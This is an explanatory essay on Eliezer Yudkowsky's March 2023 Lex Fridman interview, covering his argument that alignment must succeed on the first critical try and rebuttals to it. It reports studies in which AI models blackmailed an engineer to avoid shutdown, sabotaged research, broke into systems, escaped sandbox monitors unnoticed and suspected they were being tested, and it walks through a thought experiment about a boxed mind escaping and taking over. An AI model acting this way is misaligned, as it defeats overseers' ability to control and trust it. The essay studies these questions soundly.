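# Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Lex Fridman Podcast (March 2023): his case that AI could take over

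## What was the interview, and what did Yudkowsky say about GPT-4?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for some two decades that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they discussed with Harris (2025), in *Can We Survive AI?*

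Two and a half years before the book, on 30 March 2023, the computer scientist and podcaster Lex Fridman released a long interview with Yudkowsky as episode 368 of his show, under the title "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization". The audio version from Fridman (2023) runs for three hours and 22 minutes. On the episode's own page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he lists the topics with their starting times. The two men begin with GPT-4 (5:19), the model that OpenAI had released sixteen days earlier, and with the question whether OpenAI should make it public (28:00). They go on to what general intelligence is (44:18), alignment (52:14) and how AI might kill people (1:35:06). Superintelligence, evolution, consciousness, aliens and timelines follow from 2:27:27, and the last quarter of an hour or so is personal: ego, advice for the young, mortality, love. Alignment and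 the ways AI might kill people take up 95 minutes between them, nearly half of the whole. (The video on YouTube is about four minutes shorter, so a given passage may come somewhat earlier there.)

The episode was one of several appearances Yudkowsky made that spring. Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, had released *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) on 20 February, and its hosts were shaken enough to open it with a warning. On 29 March, the day before Fridman's episode came out, TIME magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to enforce the ban, if necessary by bombing data centers that broke it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him the day after the article and released the recording the following week. *eliezer on the lunar society podcast*,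 a LessWrong post linking to that interview, approvingly described him as being on "a real media blitz tour".

Yudkowsky told Patel that he had assumed nobody would support a halt. Friends then told him that people outside the technology industry were quite open to the idea, and it seemed foolish to him not to say what he thought should happen. He said he had not planned any of this as a clever political move.

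### The terms of the discussion

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It calculates the probabilities with a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions governed by many billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets them.

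During training, the network receives a passage of text and predicts the next word. A formula called the loss function then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. The computer uses calculus to find which way to adjust each of the network's billions of numbers to lower the penalty, then moves each one slightly in that direction. After a huge number of repetitions, the network predicts well, but the engineers can read every number in it and still not know how it does so. Yudkowsky described AIs as "grown more than built" in a later podcast discussion, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted a transcript of it.

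A network fresh from this process continues text, whether or not that answers a question. To make it helpful, companies add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Yudkowsky said that RLHF had made the model worse at estimating probabilities, a side effect also listed in Summify's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-made summary of the episode. Before RLHF, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. OpenAI had published the same finding about GPT-4.

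Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. RLHF is one attempt at this. Much of Yudkowsky's disagreement is about whether a system that produces answers people like also has the intended aims.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and do roughly the range of tasks that people can. Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree. He said on Bankless that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at a beehive and imagine a dam in the shape of a honeycomb. But humans are not fully general, or they would be as good at programming as they are at throwing things. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Yudkowsky's own standard is stricter, because it requires the AI to beat the whole of human civilization. He compares this to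 playing against a strong chess program, where a person who thinks he has seen a better move than the program's is mistaken. All of humanity would be in that position with a superintelligence, on every subject.

### GPT-4 on the threshold

Yudkowsky began by admitting that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected from what he saw as its method, which was to stack more layers of a known type of network, the transformer, and use more computing power for training. He had thought this approach would reach its limits sooner. He guessed that OpenAI had kept basically the same architecture as in GPT-3, its 2020 model, and used perhaps twenty times the computation. OpenAI had not disclosed the design, a decision he approved of.

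He had also been wrong about how AI would approach general intelligence. He had expected another discovery comparable to the transformer, followed by a system that was clearly general. Instead, he saw GPT-4 as "kind of on the threshold and neither here nor there". He compared this to boiling a frog, where a gradual enough change makes it hard to tell where the edges are. Some people called GPT-4 a spark of general intelligence and others denied it, and he did not think either side was being silly. But he objected to those who added that the real thing was fifty years away, because they could not possibly know that.

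Yudkowsky also discussed whether GPT-4 was conscious. It could write as if it were self-aware, but he thought this proved little either way because it had learned from an internet full of people discussing consciousness. He suggested using GPT-3 to find and remove every such discussion from the training text, training a model of GPT-4's size on what remained, and then questioning it. He allowed that the result would not be conclusive, but said it would be better evidence than anything available. He guessed that GPT-4 was probably not conscious. It bothered him, though, that the field had already passed the point at which characters in older science fiction would have stopped to ask, and had not decided on a new point at which to start worrying.

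Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-4 would not cause a catastrophe, but said so "with a worried note in my voice". He had based that guess on the same intuitions that had led him to think these methods could not produce a GPT-4, so he trusted them less than before. He thought it normal to be wrong now and then, but he wanted to avoid being wrong in the same direction each time, so he tried to work out what he would be wrong about next. He had been more relaxed in February, when he was asked on Bankless how much one should fear ChatGPT and answered "zero", because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong.

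Yudkowsky had badly misjudged neural networks. He had long grouped them with other approaches whose supporters hoped to get intelligence without understanding it, and he had not expected them to succeed. He used a comparison to aircraft to explain why this mistake did not discredit his views on where the technology leads. Someone who sees an unexpected aircraft design fly, he argued, should change his mind about which designs work, but has no reason to change his mind about flight, gravity, or what happens when an aircraft falls out of the sky.

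This reply is fair on one point, since the claim that machines can come to outthink people never depended on a particular design, and GPT-4 made it more plausible. But the reply covers less than he needs, because how an AI behaves may depend a good deal on how it was made. Patel pressed him on this, suggesting that a model that has learned from human writing might start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky thought not. He argued that an actor doesn't turn into the character he plays, and that a network that must predict everybody on the internet isn't being brought up as any one person. He may be right, but this is an argument about designs, and he had just admitted a serious mistake on that subject. The missing jump also matters. On Bankless he had described the likely catastrophe as a big advance in a single laboratory that carries a system past some critical point, such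 as being able to write the next AI. Progress by small steps could still reach such a point, but it gives people more to observe on the way.

### Should OpenAI have published it?

Open-sourcing a model like GPT-4 means publishing the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run or alter it and nobody can take it back. Fridman had recently interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's transparency, among other things, and he made the case to Yudkowsky for more of it. He said GPT-4 was probably not close to AGI, and that if outsiders could study its structure, training and data now, while it was still weak, they might learn a great deal about alignment before the problem became urgent.

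Yudkowsky flatly opposed open-sourcing GPT-4. He called open source a noble ideal in its place, but not for powerful things that their makers do not understand and can hardly control. He said that aligning such a system takes time, if anyone can do it at all, and that publishing it uses up that time. He did not think researchers would learn nearly fast enough even with full access. He thought OpenAI should rename itself "Closed AI" and sell GPT-4 to businesses for use behind the scenes, where it would attract less excitement and less new investment. Fridman objected that others would build and release such models anyway. According to TwinMind's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, another automatic summary, Yudkowsky answered that one still should not do it first, just as a country should not add to its nuclear weapons because another country might.

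Fridman was right that others would openly release a model like GPT-4. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it reported to be competitive with GPT-4, and no disaster came of it. Much of the safety research outside the big companies now relies on open models like this because outside researchers can study their internals, which they could never do with GPT-4. This supports Fridman's side for models about as strong as GPT-4. Yudkowsky's main objection was about pace, and it is much harder to test because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved if every company had kept its models to itself.

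### His remedy

Yudkowsky told Fridman that if humanity were trying to survive in a straightforward way, it would shut down the large GPU clusters, the halls of specialized chips on which companies train their models, and allow no more giant training runs. It should use the time gained to make people smarter, in the hope that they could then solve alignment. He preferred this to building a smarter machine because many people already have the kindness worth keeping, while a network trained from scratch would have to acquire it.

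He did not present this as likely to work. He told Patel it was a "Hail Mary" pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, and doubted that there was time for genetically engineered children to grow up. Other long shots were training people with brain scanners to notice when they rationalize, or scanning a brain and running it as software. A ban on large training runs would also become less effective over time, because training algorithms keep improving and the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year. A halt would therefore have to last for decades while becoming steadily harder to maintain. Leaving aside whether governments would agree to it, this seems the weakest part of the plan.

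Patel objected that calling a halt over models that are not yet dangerous looks like crying wolf, and he suggested saving the public's attention for GPT-6. Yudkowsky agreed that the existing models were not dangerous. But he did not know what GPT-5 would be able to do, and he feared that by the time it arrived, earlier models would be "everywhere and in everything" and stopping would be harder, both politically and technically.

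### GPT-4's successors

No government ordered the halt. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and released GPT-5 that August. The announcement of a later model, Astra, prompted Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In mid-November 2026 OpenAI released the current version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, but models of this generation work on their own for long stretches and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

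Several of Yudkowsky's remarks about what would follow GPT-4 can be compared with what happened. On Bankless he had hoped that the technology would stall in a ten-year "AI winter", but he correctly predicted that it would not. He told Patel that the chance of the world surviving GPT-5's launch was "more than 50%". The world did survive, but such a loose forecast of survival earns little credit for coming true. He told Fridman that GPT-5 might be "more unambiguously" a general intelligence, but he named no test by which to judge this, and people still argue about whether the far stronger models of 2026 qualify.

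His best forecast was about the economy. He expected that turning back would be even harder once businesses and the public had adopted GPT-5. That adoption has certainly happened, with OpenAI counting 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. It has plausibly made a halt harder, since so many people and firms would now lose something by it, but no government has tried one.

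## Why does he say alignment cannot be learned by trial and error?

Yudkowsky wanted a halt because he believes that people will have to align a superintelligence correctly the first time, and people almost never solve hard technical problems that way. He gave Fridman the argument in the part of the interview on alignment, which begins at 52:14. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Scientists usually solve hard problems by getting them wrong, surviving, and trying something else.
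2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to try something else.
3. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but what works on those may fail on a much stronger one.
4. The first critical try therefore has to succeed. This is the first time an AI is so capable that nobody can undo a failure of alignment.

He told Fridman that researchers would probably solve alignment in twenty or fifty years if everyone came back to life after each failed superintelligence and could study what had gone wrong. He does not think alignment is impossible, or even harder than building AI was.

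Yudkowsky contrasted alignment with the work of AI's founders, who met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They had proposed to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one such problem if a well-chosen group worked on it for a summer. Their estimate was off by decades, but the mistake did no harm. They had time to learn that the problem was harder than it looked and to warn younger researchers. Yudkowsky said that if they had needed to get AI right on the first try to survive, everybody would now be dead.

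The comparison supports the first step of his argument well, but it works only if the third is already true. The Dartmouth group had almost nothing to practise on, whereas whoever builds the first superintelligence will have worked for years with systems nearly as capable. The dispute is over whether that practice would help much.

Yudkowsky added that the critical moment may come before an AI can kill everyone, once it can get onto computers that its makers don't monitor and can run and improve itself there. People might then live for some time after the mistake that doomed them. This threshold is lower and harder to notice. Failure at that point is also less certain to be final, since people would still have some time to find the machines and switch them off.

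### "AGI Ruin"

Most of this argument comes from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a post of some forty numbered points that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. The third point is that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and he wrote that most of the danger comes from this. He would have accepted any method that gave a powerful AI a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, they lack the knowledge such a book would hold and the retries needed to write it.

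He gave several reasons why success with weak systems may not carry over to powerful ones. Nobody can let an AI kill its operators and then mark the result as wrong, so all the training has to happen in safe conditions and still hold in dangerous ones. A weak AI never has a real chance to overpower its makers, so its good behavior is little evidence of what it would do with one. And an AI that understands its situation might behave well during tests because it knows it is being tested.

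His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever led to more surviving offspring, and for a long time people behaved more or less accordingly. Then they became much more capable in a short time and invented contraception. He concluded that abilities carry over to new situations better than aims do. False beliefs lead to mistakes that expose them in any situation, but nothing similar corrects an aim that happened to match the training and fits badly elsewhere. Evolution is only one example, though, and it has no foresight. Natural selection could not inspect its products, choose their experiences or retrain them when they went wrong, and AI companies do all three.

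According to the post, stopping at weak AI would not solve the problem either, because other developers would build strong AI. He guessed that two years after the first group became able to destroy the world, five more groups would also be able to.

### Why weaker AIs might not help

Fridman asked whether AI systems too weak to be dangerous could do the alignment research. Yudkowsky answered, at around 1:25:00, that the problem is the verifier, meaning whatever judges an AI's output during training or use, such as a human rater. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards output that raters approve of. When raters can tell whether an answer is correct, as they can tell who won a chess game, the system learns to give correct answers. In alignment they often cannot, and people who have worked on the subject for years still disagree about which approaches have any chance of working.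 Training then rewards persuasive mistakes along with good answers, and a more capable system is more persuasive.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals for aligning a superintelligence and 10 of them are right. The verifier is good: it passes 95% of the right ones and only 5% of the wrong ones. On average it passes 9.5 right proposals and 49.5 wrong ones, so about 16% of those it passes are right. If the wrong proposals become persuasive enough to pass half the time, 495 of them get through and the share falls to about 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are right, and the verifier passes a share *t* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, then the share of right ones among those it passes is

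*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on how rare good proposals are. If half of the 1,000 were right, 95% of the proposals that passed the same verifier would be right, or about 66% if the verifier let through half of the wrong ones. A second check also helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. With 10 right proposals and two independent verifiers of the original quality, about 78% of the proposals that pass both would be right. But a proposal written to persuade people may well persuade both verifiers, and then the second check adds little. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where right answers are rare and all the checks rely on the same kind of human judgment.

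### Is checking easier than solving?

Many people reply that checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 is right. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to invent RLHF, argued in a June 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin" that checking is easier in research too. Alignment researchers can also test a proposal on a model instead of taking it on trust.

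A 2026 experiment supports him for problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work as alignment researchers. Each copy took on one of ten known faults, such as deception or flattery, read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a smaller model for about half an hour at a time. The results were scored on public benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and worked on a benchmark not used in the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

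However, the benchmarks stood in for human judgment, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose these faults. They cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets mistakes through. Yudkowsky is worried about tasks of that kind. A researcher can test a proposal on today's models, but what finally matters is how it will work on a superintelligence, and the only direct test of that is the critical try. Weaker AIs can evidently help with a good deal of alignment research, but nobody has shown that they can help with the part he considers decisive.

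The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested how well one kind of verifier keeps up with stronger models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Even so, the share of bad actions that got past the monitor at least tripled, which is the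 kind of change that causes the harm in the worked example.

### Carlsmith on "first critical tries"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the central phrase in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (June 2024). He argued that the lack of a second chance matters only if failure is fairly likely to begin with. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, because they could not learn from the mistake if it were poisoned, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after practising in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometers of the surface.

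On this account, Yudkowsky's argument depends almost entirely on its third step, which says that practice with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Carlsmith takes that worry seriously, mainly because an AI might pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later.

He also asked whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He tied it to the first time that AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all of humanity if it tried. He distinguished four ways this could come about:

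| Who could take over | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI on its own | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs acting together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Many AIs seeking power separately within a short time | Harder, because cutting off their communication is not enough |
| Many AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Easier, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

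Carlsmith thought people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in this position, but they would probably need other powerful AIs to hold it back, and those AIs together might then be able to take over. He expected that if development continued unchecked, some group of AIs would eventually be able to do so. Yudkowsky had gone further in "AGI Ruin", arguing that setting superintelligences against each other would fail because they could study one another's code and make deals that humans could not take part in. Carlsmith saw more hope of preventing coordination among systems only somewhat more capable than people. The first critical try is therefore not inevitable in the form Yudkowsky usually describes, which involves a single AI, but it is hard to rule out every form of it.

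### Learning from smaller failures

Christiano agreed in 2022 that there would be a critical try, but he thought people could learn more than a little before it. He argued that if AI improves in small steps, each generation will fail in ways that people survive, and those failures will resemble the next generation's. GPT-4 came without the jump Yudkowsky had expected, which is consistent with this view.

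He had already replied to this in "AGI Ruin", where he accepted that weaker systems provide information and that researchers could deliberately bring about some problems early to study them. But he argued that this helps only if they correctly foresee the later problems, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on stronger systems. One of the problems is that an AI may learn to look aligned on purpose. Since nobody knows when that will start, he roughly guessed that it would be halfway through the sequence of problems. About half of the others would then first appear when an AI may already be hiding them.

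Events in 2026 partly support both Yudkowsky and Christiano. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic described changes to its practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). People survived the failures and learned from them, as Christiano would expect. But Anthropic partly blamed the break-ins on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had reported both tendencies in earlier documentation of its models, and knowing about them had not been enough to prevent the break-ins.

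### Does alignment training carry over?

The most direct evidence on the third step comes from experiments that train a model in one setting and test it in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that, when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. They traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had been enough for models that chatted but not for models that used tools and acted on their own, which is a small and harmless case of what Yudkowsky predicts.

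They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas, but the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. Then they used a different set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This set had only three million tokens (words or word fragments), but it worked as well as the best training on the dilemmas themselves, which used about 28 times as much text. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

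These results count against any claim that alignment training never carries over, because the advice and the stories helped even though they were very unlike the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that the direct method lowered the score on the test it imitated without improving the results of separate, broader audits. A company using it could therefore miss a problem that was still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

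*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described other faults in leading models, which sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful about the company's training than *Teaching Claude Why* had been. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Some training carries over surprisingly well, but nobody can yet reliably predict which training will.

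None of these experiments tests the step that concerns Yudkowsky, from systems that people can control to one that they cannot. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Tests also become less informative when a model suspects that it is being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation that it might be under evaluation. This does not mean that the model behaved well only because of the suspicion. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it would have no way to limit its bad behavior to real situations. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending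 on whether someone is monitoring them, and good results from a model that expects a test are weaker evidence than the same results from one that does not. Yudkowsky warned of this in 2022, and it has since gained more support than the other objections to learning from weaker systems.

### The bet on interpretability

Interpretability researchers hope to see what a neural network is computing inside, so that they can rely less on its behavior. Yudkowsky told Fridman he had posted a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, about whether anyone would, by the end of 2026, understand a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. In 2023 the best-known discovery was the induction head, a part of the network that detects a repeated sequence and continues it. Yudkowsky respected the work of finding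 it, but said programmers could have written such a thing by hand decades earlier.

The deadline is the end of December 2026, and the answer depends largely on what counts as new. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Nobody had programmed this, but psychologists had distinguished approximate from exact arithmetic in people by the 1990s. A strict judge could similarly reject many of the field's best findings as not new.

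Specialists disagree about the outlook for interpretability. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the most optimistic. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Two of the largest teams have lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct use. A year later, Lindsey reported that Anthropic had made a similar change because it had proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

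Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it uses monitors based on them in its products. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Yudkowsky's objection in "AGI Ruin" would apply even to better tools. If developers train a model until the detector finds no more bad thoughts, the training may have removed some of them and changed others into a form the detector misses.

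## What does the thought experiment of a mind in a box show?

Fridman asked Yudkowsky how an AI with the wrong aims might be able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky is wary of answering with a particular plan, because he can only offer one that a human could think of, and people who find a hole in it may wrongly conclude that they are safe. So from about 1:35 to 1:50 in the audio, he tried to get Fridman to imagine the conflict from the stronger side.

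### The exchange

Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a human mind made of code, running on computers that belong to aliens. Fridman would think so much faster than the aliens that they would hardly seem to move. Fridman proposed persuading them to let him out. Yudkowsky answered that this would alert the aliens, and that it would be slow because they would seem to Fridman to take a very long time to finish a sentence. He would rather escape unnoticed.

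Yudkowsky then gave an example of what he might do outside the box. The aliens have factory farms, and he would want them closed. Fridman was reluctant to force changes on a society he did not understand, since they might do harm he had not foreseen, and he was uneasy about being cast as a conqueror. Yudkowsky called his aim "world optimization", not domination. He would want to reduce suffering in the aliens' world rather than hold power over them for its own sake, and he would not want to wait for them to agree at their own speed.

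Fridman's caution is sensible, but it would only delay him. At 100 times the aliens' speed, he could study their economy for a year in less than four of their days. He would need a different reason to leave the farms alone altogether, such as a belief that the aliens are entitled to run their own world badly. The aliens would hardly care whether he called it domination. They could reopen the farms as soon as they noticed, so he would have to keep enough power to stop them. A single well-meant reform could therefore grow into a takeover, meaning lasting control against their wishes.

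### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky had used stories like this for two decades. In 2002 he ran the AI-box experiment to answer people who thought they could safely lock up a superintelligence and talk to it. He played the AI, a volunteer played its guard, and they typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The first two volunteers had been sure that nothing could persuade them to release the AI, but both released it. He won one of three later games, played for more money, and then stopped. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check what worked. Fridman proposed that the AI escape in the same way, by persuading a human to release it, but Yudkowsky now considered that too slow.

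In the 2008 short story "That Alien Message", all of humanity is in the box. People discover that they live in a simulation run by slow outsiders, work out the outsiders' physics from a few images, and escape. Half a billion years pass for them in about three of the outsiders' days, a ratio of about sixty billion to one.

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted this as an example of overrating intelligence. Yudkowsky meant only that the superintelligence would have thought of the theory as one hypothesis among others, which is possible. But for an apple falling on Earth, the predictions of Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. To choose between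 the theories, the superintelligence would need somebody to make other observations.

In a follow-up session to the Bankless interview, a few weeks before he met Fridman, Yudkowsky based the thought experiment on a billion fast copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first computers. He gave Fridman an easier version, in which Fridman only had to imagine being himself.

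### What the story assumes

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares support their book's case with vague theory and "lengthy parables and analogies" where readers would expect evidence. The same complaint applies to the box story if it is meant to prove that AI will take over. The story works better as a list of the conditions that let the captive win: he is fast, he is able enough to use the extra time, he can copy himself, the box has some connection to the outside world, and he wants something that his captors do not.

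The internet connection is the easiest assumption to defend today. AI companies routinely give their models internet access, and agents have already escaped test environments meant to contain them. Copying is also realistic, since a model is a file and a company can run thousands of instances at once. Each instance needs expensive chips, though, so an escaped model could not run copies of itself for free.

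The thought experiment covers speed but not greater ability. Fridman in the box is no cleverer than Fridman, while Yudkowsky most fears a mind that is better as well as faster. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. For greater ability, Yudkowsky relies on other evidence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction he co-wrote, cites the board game Go, saying that within about a year programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. However, Go has fixed rules and a program can easily practise it by playing millions of games against itself, whereas nobody can practise taking over the world that way.

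### How much time does speed buy?

Yudkowsky described a video of a subway station, slowed down by about 100 to 1, to show how slow the world looks to a fast mind. The people on the platform barely move. At that ratio, the captive lives through a century for every year that passes outside. If an alien takes ten seconds to answer a question, the captive waits about 17 minutes.

He also spoke of having millions of years to think. To fit that into one year outside the box, the captive would have to think at least a million times faster than the people outside, so that each of their seconds would last him about 12 days. The usual argument for such numbers is that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times. But one thought takes a great many switching operations, and current systems are nowhere near a million times human speed, so the millions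 of years don't describe them. Large language models usually write tens of times faster than people talk, or hundreds of times on specialized chips, which the subway video illustrates fairly.

Very high speeds also make it harder for copies to work together. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* gives 200 to 300 milliseconds as the typical delay for a message between distant points on Earth. A mind running at a million to one would experience that delay as about three days, while a mind running at 100 to 1 would experience it as only about 25 seconds. Copies add labor, but they cannot replace speed when each step depends on the result of the last. Ten thousand copies running at 100 to 1 do a million years of work in a year, but each copy does only a century of thinking.

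Thinking is in any case only part of most jobs. Suppose that a share *f* of the time a task takes is thinking, and that thinking becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same. The task as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the gain never passes 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of the task that is thinking | Gain if thinking is 100 times faster | Gain if thinking is a million times faster |
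|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | just under 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 999 |

A project might take 40 weeks, with 36 spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments. If thinking were 100 times faster, the 36 weeks would shrink to two and a half days. If it were a million times faster, they would shrink to 22 seconds, but the four weeks of waiting would remain, so the further speedup would hardly shorten the project.

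The formula assumes that a superintelligence would do the same job in the same way, only faster. A superintelligence might also need less of the slow part, which would strengthen Yudkowsky's case. If the four weeks were spent on four one-week experiments, and a cleverer researcher needed only the last, the limit would rise from 10 to 40. The argument is therefore about how far intelligence can reduce the need for experiments, transport and construction, which choosing a value for *s* doesn't settle.

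### Ships, factories and air conditioners

People who make physical things for a living tend to think intelligence cannot shorten physical delays by much. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) says he used to believe in a sudden takeoff after reading Yudkowsky. His company now ships a device about as complex as a phone, and work is held up when a supplier sends the wrong part or a chip warps in the oven. Shipping by boat from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, however fast anyone thinks. For a captive mind thinking 100 times faster than the people outside, those three months would feel like 25 years.

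*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes the fullest version of this objection. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer who has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how an AI comes to have the wrong aims, then cover killing everyone in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity by 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a synchronized worldwide attack without being caught. Yudkowsky's favorite comparison, to chess, fails for the same reason. One can be sure that the stronger chess player will win without knowing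 how, because the board contains nothing except the game, whereas the physical world has friction and much that no player can predict.

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, describes one of the likelier obstacles in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He writes that he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Armed forces also change slowly. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

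Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. Ten independent events that each have an 80% chance would all happen only about 11% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust any detailed story of takeover, but a weaker argument against takeover in general. The events are not independent, because a mind capable of one is more likely to be capable of the next. Steckler also lists three approaches: seizing existing weapons, building new ones, and getting armies to stand down. If each had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 29% of the time.

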